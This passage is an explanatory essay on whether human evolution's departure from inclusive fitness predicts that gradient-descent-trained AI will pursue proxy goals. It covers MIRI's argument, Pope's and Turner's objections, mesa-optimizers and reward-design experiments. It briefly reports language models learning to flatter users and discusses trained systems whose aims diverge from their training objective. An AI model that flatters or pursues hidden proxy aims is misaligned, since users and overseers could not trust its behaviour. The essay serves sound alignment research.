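# Two-level optimization and sparse feedback: how far evolution and AI training differ in forming values

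## The argument from evolution and the two objections to it

Proponents of the evolution argument infer from human history that AI systems may end up wanting something other than what their training selects for. Natural selection shaped human ancestors for reproductive success, yet people today use contraception, adopt strangers' children and eat food that harms them. Critics reply that the two processes differ in two respects. Selection acted on genomes, which only set up the brain's learning, whereas AI training changes the network itself. Selection also provided very little feedback, whereas training provides a signal for every output. How much these differences matter depends on the argument's exact claim, which takes a few terms from biology and machine learning to state.

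### Inclusive fitness and human wants

Biologists use "fitness" for an organism's success in leaving descendants. In the 1960s W. D. Hamilton broadened the measure, because an organism can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who carry copies of many of them. Hamilton's inclusive fitness, as *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* sets it out, starts from the number of adult offspring an individual would have without help or harm from others. It then adds the effects of the individual's own behavior on other individuals' offspring, each weighted by relatedness:

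inclusive fitness = own offspring (others' help and harm removed) + Σ r × (change in another individual's offspring)

An organism's inclusive fitness is the success of its genes in later generations, counting the copies that relatives carry. Relatedness, r, is 1 for an identical twin, ½ for a full sister and 0 for a random member of the population. Suppose a woman forgoes one child so that her sister can raise three more. Her act changes her inclusive fitness by −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so selection favors genes that dispose people to such acts. As *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* puts it, natural selection leads organisms to look *as if* someone had designed them to maximize their inclusive fitness. The "as if" matters because an organism can behave in ways that spread its genes without wanting to spread them.

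Sweet food is the usual example. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Against Nature*, points out that when food shortages were always a risk, nobody could get too much sweet, salty or fatty food. A forager who simply liked sweetness therefore ate well. People still have that liking now that sugar is plentiful, and those who follow it can overeat enough to die early.

Contraception is a more direct example of the same point, because it affects reproduction itself. A desire for sex was enough to produce children as long as people had no effective way to prevent pregnancy. Modern contraception gave them one, and the desire persists. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls this explanation of small families *adaptive lag* and lists several competing explanations. Evolutionary social scientists now largely agree, according to *When parental care hurts*, that very low modern fertility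 no longer maximizes fitness. Some demographers have argued, however, that small families may be adaptive, and whether humans count as a failure of selection at all is also disputed.

### How training changes a network

A neural network is a very large mathematical function. It takes in numbers that encode, say, a passage of text and produces numbers that encode a response. How it responds to an input depends on its *weights*, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. We call the trained network a *policy* when we view it as a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions.

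Training needs a measure of how badly the network has done, and this is the *loss*. When developers train a language model to predict text, the loss for each word is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of 10% incurs a loss of about 2.30. Had it given 12%, the loss would have been about 2.12. *Gradient descent* is the method that gets from the first figure towards the second. For every weight, the training program computes how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

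new weight = old weight − (step size) × (rate of change of the loss with that weight)

The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples, until the network predicts well.

Developers often have no correct answer to compare a network's output with, but they can score the output, for example by whether a person approves of a reply or whether code passes its tests. This score is called a *reward*. In reinforcement learning, developers convert rewards into a loss, so that gradient descent makes highly scored outputs more probable. The training program uses both loss and reward to change the weights, but nothing in the update rule places a copy of either inside the network as a goal. What the network comes to pursue, if anything, is a separate question, which the evolution argument addresses.

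### The premises

The argument appears in compressed form as item 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2022. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, gave it a fuller treatment in chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Put together, the two versions come to this:

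1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for one exact and simple criterion, inclusive fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not pursue inclusive fitness. They pursue proxies, things such as sweetness, sex and companionship that went along with fitness while selection was shaping them.
3. When people gained the power to remake their surroundings, pursuing these proxies stopped serving fitness, and sometimes worked against it.
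4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this outcome.
5. Therefore AI systems that developers train by gradient descent will probably come to pursue proxies too, and will depart from what they were trained for once they have options that training did not include.

The first three premises are claims about history, and the fourth applies them to machines. Both objections are to the fourth premise.

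Yudkowsky and Soares base the argument from evolution on more than a resemblance between evolution and AI training. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, they give the example of a squirrel hoarding nuts. To hoard as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, a squirrel would need a brain that could grasp winter, food, mating and the links between them. Squirrels had to get through winters long before any such brain existed, so selection favored a bare compulsion to hoard, which was easy to stumble upon and worked. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that gradient descent also settles on whatever mechanism most easily improves behavior now. MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but maintains that both find minimal, simple solutions first and build on them.

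Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* gives a second supporting argument, which relies less on biology. A network with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. But an aim that agrees with the loss on every training case and disagrees with it elsewhere doesn't raise the loss during training, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. If this is right, there would still be some reason to expect proxies even if the comparison with evolution failed altogether.

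The supplement's modern example is less persuasive. Developers often reinforced language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like a drive to flatter instead of an aim to help. But if the people scoring the replies rewarded flattery, a flattering model has learned exactly what it was trained to do, and the fault lies in the reward. *The Problem* itself distinguishes *outer alignment*, choosing the right goal to train for, from *inner alignment*, getting that goal into the system. The evolution argument is about inner alignment. It is supposed to be persuasive because the criterion in the human case was definite and people still did not adopt it.

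The argument's force also depends on how strong a conclusion one draws from it. Item 16 is aimed at proposals which assume that enough training on a simple criterion yields a system that wants exactly that. A single counterexample is enough to refute this assumption, and humans appear to be one. The book makes a stronger claim, as reported in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). It forecasts that developers will almost certainly fail to give AI systems inner drives that stay aligned with human well-being outside training, and that what the systems want may be as far from human flourishing as sucralose, a sweetener without energy or nutritional value, is from sugar. One counterexample cannot support that forecast unless AI training is relevantly similar to human evolution.

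### Two failures under one word

The word "drifted", as used in the claim that human values drifted away from fitness, covers two failures that have different causes and might have different remedies.

The first is that people never tried to maximize inclusive fitness, in any environment. As Yudkowsky noted in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, no human had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. Long before brains could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from reward signals for eating, mating and other events that reliably accompanied reproduction. When hominids began to plan, they planned how to get more of those same rewards. Pinker also distinguishes a mind's goals from the metaphorical goals of its genes. In his account, people want health, lovers, children and friends, and these wants spread genes without being about genes. Strictly speaking, nothing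 drifted here, because people never had the aim in the first place.

The other failure is a broken proxy, in which wants that once served fitness stopped serving it when the environment changed. Unlike the first, this failure can be dated, at least to a period. According to item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, the break came late, during a burst of technology that included contraception and was very fast by the standards of natural selection; farming alone did not cause it. In an October 2025 interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what people pursued and what training favored became a big one after a "technological upgrade".

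The broken proxy depends on the missing aim, but the aim can be missing even while the proxy still works. *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines agents who care only about inclusive fitness. They would eat because they believed food was necessary for reproduction, and would give up candy on learning that it had become harmful. They would not bother with sex that involved birth control. They would treat a change of environment as a new fact to take into account. A forager with ordinary human wants, by contrast, lacked the aim from the start but might still have raised a large family, and an observer who counted only children and grandchildren would have noticed nothing wrong.

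In AI, the aim would be missing if a network scored well in training for the sake of something other than what the developers intended. The proxy would break when this difference began to show in the network's behavior. Good behavior in training is therefore weak evidence about the network's aim, though it is good evidence about how the network behaves in situations like those in training.

### The two objections

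The first objection is that natural selection and gradient descent adjust different things. In a *two-level optimization*, an outer loop searches over settings for a learning process and scores each setting by how the resulting learner turns out. Natural selection is an outer loop of this kind, and its settings are genes. Genes build a brain with inborn *reward circuitry*, the parts that determine which experiences reinforce behavior, and the brain then forms its wants in an inner loop, by learning over a lifetime. Selection never acts directly on those wants, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights that make up the policy. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls the near-total mismatch between human values and fitness an "easily predicted consequence" of the two-level arrangement, which Pope considers specific to evolution. Pope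 adds that modern people are fresh learners who grew up in a different environment, not ancestral people moved to a new one, so the human case does not show a finished system going wrong after deployment.

The second objection concerns *feedback density*, meaning how often a process receives a signal, how much information the signal carries, and how finely it assigns credit. Selection depends, in effect, on how well an organism reproduced over its whole life, which doesn't show which act or desire made the difference. *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* points out, against the argument from evolution, that selection could not penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Gradient descent uses a loss for each output and computes a direction of change for each weight, and developers who see a model misbehave can write new training examples to correct it.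 Critics infer that an AI is far less likely than an evolved organism to end up valuing an unintended proxy.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend the argument, describe both differences in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book. They suggest that the small genome may even have helped to make people genuinely friendly. They and their critics disagree about what the differences imply.

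### What it would mean to remove the reason for drift

The two differences between evolution and AI training could affect the argument in three ways. They *remove* the reason to expect drift if the human case gives no grounds for expecting it in a process without two levels and sparse feedback. They *weaken* that reason if drift in such a process is less likely or smaller but still reasonable to expect. They *leave it in place* if whatever made human wants depart from fitness operates just as strongly without those features. Pope claims that the differences remove the reason. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue from June 2024, holds the last position, granting that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denying that the differences are relevant to the lesson.

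Nobody has figures for how often minds like ours drift, but suppose for illustration that a process with both features produces serious drift 90% of the time. If the same process without them produced it 1% of the time, the differences would, for practical purposes, remove the reason to expect serious drift. If the figure were 40%, the differences would weaken that reason, but a developer would still have a lot to worry about.

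Removal is the hardest of these to establish, because even if evolution's two levels and poor feedback contributed to the result, some other cause may have been sufficient by itself. One obvious candidate is that many different aims can fit the same training signal. If removal were established, AI systems could still be unsafe, since developers could reward the wrong thing.

The conclusion may also differ between the two failures. Developers who keep training a model as its circumstances change might repair each proxy as it breaks without ever giving the model the missing aim. The model would then behave well as long as the corrections came in time.

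## How natural selection shaped values through a learning process

The two-level objection depends on how genes and learning each contribute to what a person wants. This section traces these contributions through one generation, from birth to death, using a few symbols to describe them precisely enough to compare with the training of a neural network.

### One generation in symbols

A person's genome, g, sets the brain's initial wiring, the rule by which experience changes that wiring, and the reward circuitry. Erden (2025) explains in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* that a genome encodes processes that cells carry out during development, and that the organism's structure emerges from those processes. The genome therefore does not contain a plan of the adult brain.

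Let E stand for the environment in which the person grows up, and w for the state of the brain, meaning the strengths of its many trillions of connections. Learning changes w from moment to moment:

w ← w + Δ_g(w, x)

Here x is what the person is experiencing, and Δ_g is the change that the learning rule makes. The subscript g shows that genes set the rule. Pope assumes two updates a second and a generation of 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person. The resulting brain state depends on both genes and surroundings, so we can write it as w(g, E).

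A person's wants are part of w(g, E), and some of them are several steps removed from any inborn reward. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how people make up new goals as they go along. He proposes that they choose goals using a higher-order objective, which depends on features of the person rather than on an external task.

What people want and know affects how many children they raise. Let F(w) be the number of children who survive to adulthood. (Inclusive fitness would add the weighted effects on relatives, which don't change the structure of the process.) Selection then alters how common each genome is:

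p′(g) = p(g) × F(w(g, E)) / F̄

In this formula, p(g) is the share of the population with genome g, p′(g) is that share in the next generation, and F̄ is the average number of children across the population. A genome whose carriers raise 10% more children than average becomes 10% more common. The formula leaves out mutation and the mixing of genes in sexual reproduction.

Then the person dies, and w disappears. The children inherit copies of genes, build new brains and start learning again.

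In the same notation, the update rule for gradient descent is:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the network's weights, L is the loss, ∇L(w) lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and η is the step size. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so the network keeps what it has learned.

The chain rule of calculus shows why this matters. Suppose that a small change in a gene alters some feature of its carriers' brains, and that this feature affects how many children they raise. Then:

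effect of the gene on fitness = (dF/dw) × (dw/dg)

The factor dF/dw is how much fitness would change if the brain feature changed. The factor dw/dg is how far the gene can shift that feature, given how people learn in their environment. Selection depends only on the product of the two. A different set of wants might double a person's offspring, but if no gene variant in the population produces those wants, dw/dg is zero and selection does not bring them about. Gradient descent has no such factor, because it computes how the loss depends on w and then changes w directly.

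Gradient descent acts directly on the weights that produce a network's behavior, whereas natural selection has never acted directly on the brain that produces an animal's behavior. Even so, gradient descent does not directly adjust any aims a network has, because those aims depend on the weights in some complicated way that nobody specified.

Lifetime learning can steer selection even though none of it passes to the next generation. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls this nonheritable learning and illustrates it with a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings brings success. Without learning, a string with 19 correct bits does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor strings that are closer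 to the target. Frank then lets each individual try random changes to its string during its life. Individuals that start closer to the target are more likely to find it, so selection favors closer starting points. A successful individual passes on the string it inherited, so its descendants have to find the solution again.

Pope acknowledges that human culture is a partial exception to the loss of w, because people teach their children some of what they have learned. He calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning lasted. But teaching changes the environment in which the next brain learns rather than copying a brain state, so it belongs to E in the notation above.

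### Three levels and two training runs

Pope matches the parts of human learning with the parts of AI training as follows.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Configures the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connectome (the pattern of connections between neurons) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies stored learning to the present situation | Activations (the momentary firing of neurons) | Activations (the numbers passing through the network) |

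In this scheme, an AI system's weights correspond to a brain's connections, and the program that sets such things as the network's design, loss and step size corresponds to the genome. Natural selection acted on the genome, whereas gradient descent changes the weights, much as human learning changes the brain's connections. If this matching is right, the way rewards shape a person's wants during life is a much better guide to what training will do to a network than the way selection shaped the species.

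Pope argues that modern people are fresh learners, not ancestral people moved to a new environment, and calls the two groups different "training runs". In the notation above, comparing them means comparing w(g, E₁) with w(g, E₂), where E₁ is the ancestral environment and E₂ the modern one. A developer who worries about deployment wants to know instead how one fixed w behaves first in E₁ and then in E₂.

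Two systems that learned from different data will usually differ more than one system does when its inputs change. Pope concludes that people who treat evolutionary history as humanity's training data will underestimate how stable an AI system's behavior is.

This is correct about anyone who grew up with modern technology, but it fits less well where the surroundings changed during a person's life. A woman who was thirty in 1960, when the contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States, had formed her desires without it. She could start taking it within the week, and those same desires would stop leading to children. She was still learning, unlike a network with frozen weights, but the pill affected her fertility without first having to change what she wanted.

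### A gene for the taste of sugar

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two levels interact. Suppose that a gene sets the reward r that a person feels on eating something sweet, and that it comes in two variants. Variant A gives a reward of 1 and variant B a reward of 2. Let w be just one feature of the brain, the strength of the learned want for sweet food. It starts at zero, and every sweet meal moves it a tenth of the way towards the reward:

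w ← w + 0.1 × (r − w)

After 50 sweet meals, the want w exceeds 99% of r, so it is about 1 in carriers of A and about 2 in carriers of B. People look for sweet food 5 × w times a week. One search in five succeeds in the ancestral environment, and every search succeeds where shops sell ice cream. A person who eats nothing sweet raises two children on average. Each of the first three sweet meals in a week adds 0.1 to that average, and each one after the third subtracts 0.05.

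| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per week | 5 | 10 |
| Sweet meals per week, food scarce | 1 | 2 |
| Surviving children, food scarce | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| Sweet meals per week, ice cream on sale | 5 | 10 |
| Surviving children, ice cream on sale | 2.20 | 1.95 |

While food is scarce, carriers of B have larger families. If half the population carries B at the start, about 99% carry it after 100 generations. Once shops make food plentiful, the advantage reverses and selection begins to remove B. Four generations later, or roughly a century, more than 98% of people still carry it. Its share would take another 34 generations to fall to half.

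The gene only sets the size of a reward and holds no information about children or ice cream. A girl with variant B who grows up near a shop has to learn to want ice cream by eating it and feeling a reward of 2. Pope emphasizes this learning step. Her learning worked as reinforcement always works, and the only lesson Pope draws for AI is that a learner tends to repeat what someone rewards it for.

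If we remove the outer level, gradient descent can adjust w directly, with a loss equal to minus the number of surviving children. Suppose w starts at 2 and the shops are open. At that point the loss rises by 0.25 for each unit of w, so with a step size of 0.4 every update lowers w by 0.1. After 14 updates w is 0.6, which leads to three sweet meals a week, the best possible number. Selection would have needed many centuries to repair the broken proxy.

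The result is different if training ends before the shops open. With food scarce, a person needs 15 searches to find three sweet meals, so gradient descent raises w to 3. Once ice cream goes on sale, a want of 3 leads to 15 sweet meals a week and 1.7 surviving children, fewer than even the carriers of B have. A proxy can therefore fail without two levels of optimization, if training fits a want to one environment and the want then stays the same in another.

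Direct training also didn't supply the missing aim in either case. However well w was adjusted, it remained a want for sweet food. This is partly because the example gives the learner nothing else to want. A large network might be able to represent the intended aim and come to pursue it, but we can't tell whether it would from the fact that gradient descent changes w directly.

### Why selection could not supply the missing aim

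Pope argues that evolution could not have made people value inclusive fitness itself. A person must have the concept of inclusive fitness to value it, and no ancestral human had that concept. Since none of them valued inclusive fitness, there was no variation for selection to act on.

The simplest form of the Price equation, which Frank uses as a common description of selection and learning, makes the argument precise. Let v be how strongly a person values inclusive fitness for its own sake, and suppose that children inherit v unchanged. Then:

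change in the average of v = Cov(F, v) / F̄

Cov(F, v), the covariance of F and v, is positive if people with a higher v tend to have more children. When v is zero for everybody, the covariance is also zero, and the average v doesn't change. It doesn't matter how many children a person with a high v would have had, because no such person existed.

People today can learn about inclusive fitness from a textbook, but hardly anyone who does adopts it as a goal. Pope argues that selection produced reward circuitry that worked through concepts people's ancestors could learn, such as food, lovers and children. It would be an enormous coincidence if that circuitry also attached value to a concept that arrived long after the circuitry evolved.

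One critic replied that ancestral people did have some sense of how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was. Pope grants that they had related concepts, and adds that people are indeed more likely to value these than to value inclusive fitness. But a person who wanted as many surviving grandchildren as possible, above everything else, would come close to pursuing fitness, and might donate to every sperm bank that would take him. The concepts this requires are ancient, so their absence can't explain why such people are rare, which leaves a gap in Pope's argument.

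Pope separately attributes this to delay. Grandchildren arrive decades after the acts that led to them, far too late for anyone to learn which acts to repeat. Brains therefore reward things that come earlier and more often, such as sex. This explanation depends on what ancestral people could learn from, rather than what they could think about. How much difference poor feedback makes is a separate question.

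An earlier version of the argument appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They consider how much information it would take to specify each possible aim. Early humans could not infer from what they saw that DNA existed, or how their actions affected its spread. For them to pursue fitness, the genome would have had to supply an inborn model of DNA and of everything that helps it spread. An aim such as getting food or avoiding pain needs a much shorter description, because it refers to things that humans can sense. All inborn information has to pass through what they call "the information funnel of DNA", so selection would strongly favor the shorter description.

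This reason does not carry over directly to AI. Hubinger and colleagues say that deep learning has no such funnel, because it selects weights directly. AI systems may also have the relevant concept. Pope expects them to acquire a conception of human values during training, which for a language model would come from the enormous amount of human writing it learns to predict. Having the concept makes it possible for training to attach an aim to it, but doesn't guarantee that this will happen.

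Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a ready-made proxy saves the effort of working out which actions serve a distant aim, an argument that doesn't depend on DNA. They imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To learn not to stub her toe, she would have to realize that stubbing it slightly reduced her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who simply dislikes pain doesn't need this reasoning and can think about other things. They call such proxies *pre-computation*, because the outer process has already selected what is worth pursuing. A more complex environment increases both the work a proxy saves and the number of possible proxies.

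They apply the same reasoning to networks that gradient descent has trained. Their main subject is the *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that itself searches for actions which score well on some objective. They describe its relation to training with two formulas, slightly simplified here:

θ* = the θ for which the policy π_θ scores highest on O_base

π_θ = the policy that scores highest on O_mesa, given θ

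In these formulas, θ is the system's parameters, O_base is the objective the training process uses, and O_mesa is the objective the trained system pursues. The training process evaluates θ by the policy's results and never compares O_mesa with O_base. Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* describes this gap for gradient descent, and it exists for natural selection as well. In Hubinger and colleagues' case for proxies, the part about description length through DNA therefore applies only to genomes, while the other parts would hold without a genome.

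### What a genome can point to

Even when the brain forms a useful concept, genes may have no way of attaching a reward to it. Alex Turner makes this case in a 2022 essay, *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, by comparing the genome's position with an engineer's. Suppose an engineer wants a network to care about trees. The network will probably learn a concept of a tree, but before training nobody can say which of its parts will encode the concept or in what form, so the engineer can't write code in advance that detects when the concept is active and rewards the network for it.

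According to Turner, a genome faces the same difficulty with a brain. It can't hard-wire a circuit that activates when somebody thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner, because those thoughts have no fixed location that a gene could refer to. Sensory nerves, however, are in predictable places, so genes could connect those leaving the eye to a crude detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

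Turner uses the example of people blind from birth to argue against the idea that concepts settle in roughly the same places in everyone's brain. Their brains organize their functions very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit that checked one fixed place for the concept of a person, that circuit would check the wrong place in their brains, and they would lack whatever concern for others it was supposed to produce. Turner first put the chance that genes access several interesting kinds of thought below 4%, raised it to about 8% after a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

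Humans have far fewer genes than synapses, which also suggests that most of what adults want is not inborn. A contributor to the discussion of *The heritability of human values* points out that humans have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion synapses. The contributor guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of something like computer code, while describing everything one adult wants would take millions or billions.

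*The heritability of human values* draws on behavior genetics, the study of how far genes account for differences between people, to criticize the idea that values are mostly learned. But heritability is weaker evidence against the two-level account than it may seem, because a value can be highly heritable even when the genome doesn't specify its content. In the sweetness example, every difference in how much people want sugar comes from a gene, yet each person learned to want it.

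Fear of snakes, an apparent counterexample to Turner's view, may be compatible with it. People and other primates learn this fear so easily that many psychologists have thought it inborn, and a snake is a particular kind of thing in the world, not a simple sensation like sweetness. A comment on Turner's essay describes how research has since moved towards a different account, in which genes produce a visual system that directs extra attention to snake-like shapes, and people are more likely to come to fear these shapes because they notice them more. If this is right, the genome doesn't need access to the concept of a snake, only to some visual features, which Turner allows.

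Other replies to Turner are harder to answer in this way. One cites imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its mother. An inborn circuit responds to something like a large object that moves and stays nearby. For a short period early in life, that object is nearly always the mother, and the chick's brain uses the signal to learn a much more accurate concept of her, which then guides the chick in place of the circuit. The circuit thus leads the chick to a concept that the circuit itself doesn't contain. This can fail, as when chicks imprint on humans, but it works in a normal environment. Turner answers that imprinting still depends on what the chick can see and hear, so it doesn't show that genes can do the same for abstract ideas such as being cheated.

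Jan Kulveit, another critic, points out that animals had elaborate systems for regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning. When the cortex evolved, it learned to predict the signals from those older systems. Merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off an old bodily fear response, so genes are connected to some quite sophisticated thoughts. Turner agreed that the essay should have said more about this, but knew of no evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

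There may also be more inborn signals than a phrase like "reward circuitry" suggests. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution gave the brain many highly specific training signals, which may teach different parts of the cortex different things.

If these critics are right, selection had finer control over human wants than Turner believes, and dw/dg is larger for many of them. That would help explain why people care so reliably about their children. It would not have helped selection produce a desire for inclusive fitness, though, because the brain had no concept of inclusive fitness for the genome to find. The critics' replies therefore weaken Turner's argument more than Pope's.

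Both arguments, like the argument from description length, address why humans did not evolve to aim at genetic fitness itself. The drives they evolved instead can stop tracking fitness because the environment also changes faster than selection can alter the genes.

### Experiments that search for the best reward

The arguments so far came without experiments, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated both levels on a computer to find which inborn rewards would do best. Their learners, or agents, live in a grid of 36 squares and learn by reinforcement. An outer search compares *reward functions*, rules that set how much reward an agent feels in each situation. For each reward function, the researchers simulated whole lifetimes in a range of environments and averaged the agent's fitness count across them. The *optimal* reward function is the one with the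 highest average fitness. In the notation used earlier, the reward function is part of g, what the agent learns is w, and the agent's learning never uses the fitness count F.

In the first experiment one corner of the grid has food and another has water, in places that differ from one environment to the next. An agent that eats is free of hunger for one time step, and its fitness goes up by one. Drinking adds nothing to fitness. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and gave each agent a life of 75,000 steps. This was the best one:

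| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

An agent spends most of its life hungry, so the first two rows matter most. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions did better than the best one based only on fitness, and all of them included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that agents kept drinking and didn't eat enough. The most obvious way to reward fitness, which is to give a positive value for eating and zero for everything else, did very badly.

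In the second experiment, the food is inside two boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one version, no food appears for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing an agent does until then can add to its fitness. Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready when the food appeared. Agents whose reward reflected only fitness had to start learning about boxes at that point. An observer of the first 10,000 steps might describe the successful agents as curious or playful.

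These results support part of the first objection. When an outer process can set only a learner's rewards, and selects them strictly by fitness, the resulting rewards can still differ from fitness. The agents couldn't have valued fitness itself, because the experimenters gave them no concept of it. The simulations don't show a proxy breaking, because the experimenters never moved the agents to a world where water had become useless. If they had, the agents would have kept drinking, at least at first.

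The outer loop of a two-level process can also use detailed feedback. Instead of trying thousands of candidate reward functions, Barto (2010) used a method that computes how fitness changes as the reward function changes, then improves the reward function step by step. On the same two problems, this method found high-performing reward functions from a random start. Two-level optimization and sparse feedback, the two differences between evolution and AI training, therefore need not occur together.

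### Why limited learners do better with other rewards

It seems odd that an agent should achieve more fitness when its reward is for something else. The learning rule that Singh and colleagues used, called Q-learning, helps to explain it. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much future reward will follow if it takes action a in state s, and revises the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q available in the next state)]

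Here r is the reward just received, α is the speed of learning, and γ, which was 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. If only eating brings a reward, only the estimate for eating rises at first. The next time the agent approaches the food, the estimate for the step before eating rises a little, and on later approaches the estimates for earlier steps rise too. Drinking acquires a value only after these increases have spread back across the grid to the water. With a penalty for thirst, drinking changes the reward immediately.

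If it could explore forever, Q-learning would eventually find the best behavior whichever reward it was given, so an agent with an endless life would have much less use for a penalty on thirst. The agents in the simulation had 75,000 steps, and much of the benefit of a good reward function was that it helped them waste fewer steps.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* by varying how limited the agent was. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, and its designer wants it to eat as many as possible. The bird plans a limited number of steps ahead, so when a worm is farther away than that, a reward for eating doesn't help it choose a direction. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for doing things it hadn't done recently, which made it search the corridors systematically.

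At a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random regardless of its reward. At intermediate depths, the added reward helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as planning two steps further. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could foresee everything it needed to, and no other reward did better than the designer's goal.

The gap was very large in a second version, where the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. Rewarded only for eating, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 it would have eaten by moving at random. With the best reward found, it ate 0.0745. That reward gave a weight of 0.989 to doing things the bird hadn't done recently and only 0.147 to eating. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked, and so didn't need that extra reward, ate 0.1153.

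The planning experiment had two levels throughout, with the designer choosing the reward and the bird learning from it. Yet once the bird could plan far enough ahead, the designer lost nothing by giving it the true goal. Two levels alone are therefore not enough to make proxies the better choice. In these experiments, proxies helped because the learner was limited and the outer process could compensate for those limits through the reward function.

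Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the same holds in general, so that a learner without limits would never need a goal different from its designer's. But ancestral humans had short lives and could not trace the effect of a meal on the number of their great-grandchildren, so a genome that rewarded sweetness would have done better than one that somehow rewarded fitness.

More capable AI systems can trace the consequences of their actions further, which should reduce the advantage of a proxy. But any real network has limited computation for each output, so Hubinger and colleagues' argument about pre-computation applies to it as it does to the child with the stubbed toe. Because gradient descent has no separate reward circuitry to work on, it would have to build such proxies into the weights.

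## How much feedback evolution and gradient descent receive

Barto's reward search had two levels but still used detailed feedback, so the objection about sparse feedback needs its own argument. Signal frequency, the information in each signal (measured in *bits*) and credit assignment need separate comparisons.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. More generally, an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-eight outcome carries three bits.

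### Speed limits on selection

Suppose that every pair of parents has 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. Selection has kept one child in eight, which gives it at most three bits to work with. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* uses this example and traces the reasoning back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. If selection keeps a fraction f of the offspring, the limit is:

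bits gained per generation ≤ log₂(1/f)

For example, a type of organism might start as 1/64 of the population. If it eventually replaces every other type, the population has gained log₂ 64 = 6 bits, because an outcome that had a probability of 1/64 is now certain. When selection keeps one child in eight, the type's share can grow at most eightfold per generation, which happens if all its children survive. It therefore needs at least two generations to take over, gaining three bits in each.

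J. B. S. Haldane had earlier worked out how many deaths selection needs to spread a gene variant through a population, and found that the number doesn't depend on the strength of selection. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura pointed out that this number exactly equals the information the population gains. In 1961 he put the maximum gain at one bit per generation for a population that doubles and then loses half its members.

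Robert Worden reached nearly the same limit in 1995 for species that reproduce sexually. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair. This is the formula above with f = 2/N. Worden counts only information that appears in observable traits. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. The limit covers all traits together, so the brain gets only part of it.

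Actual rates could be much lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It can't appear all at once, because the chance of getting 40 bits right at random is about one in a trillion. So it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each worth 2% in fitness. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so all 40 bits take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

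### What sex changes

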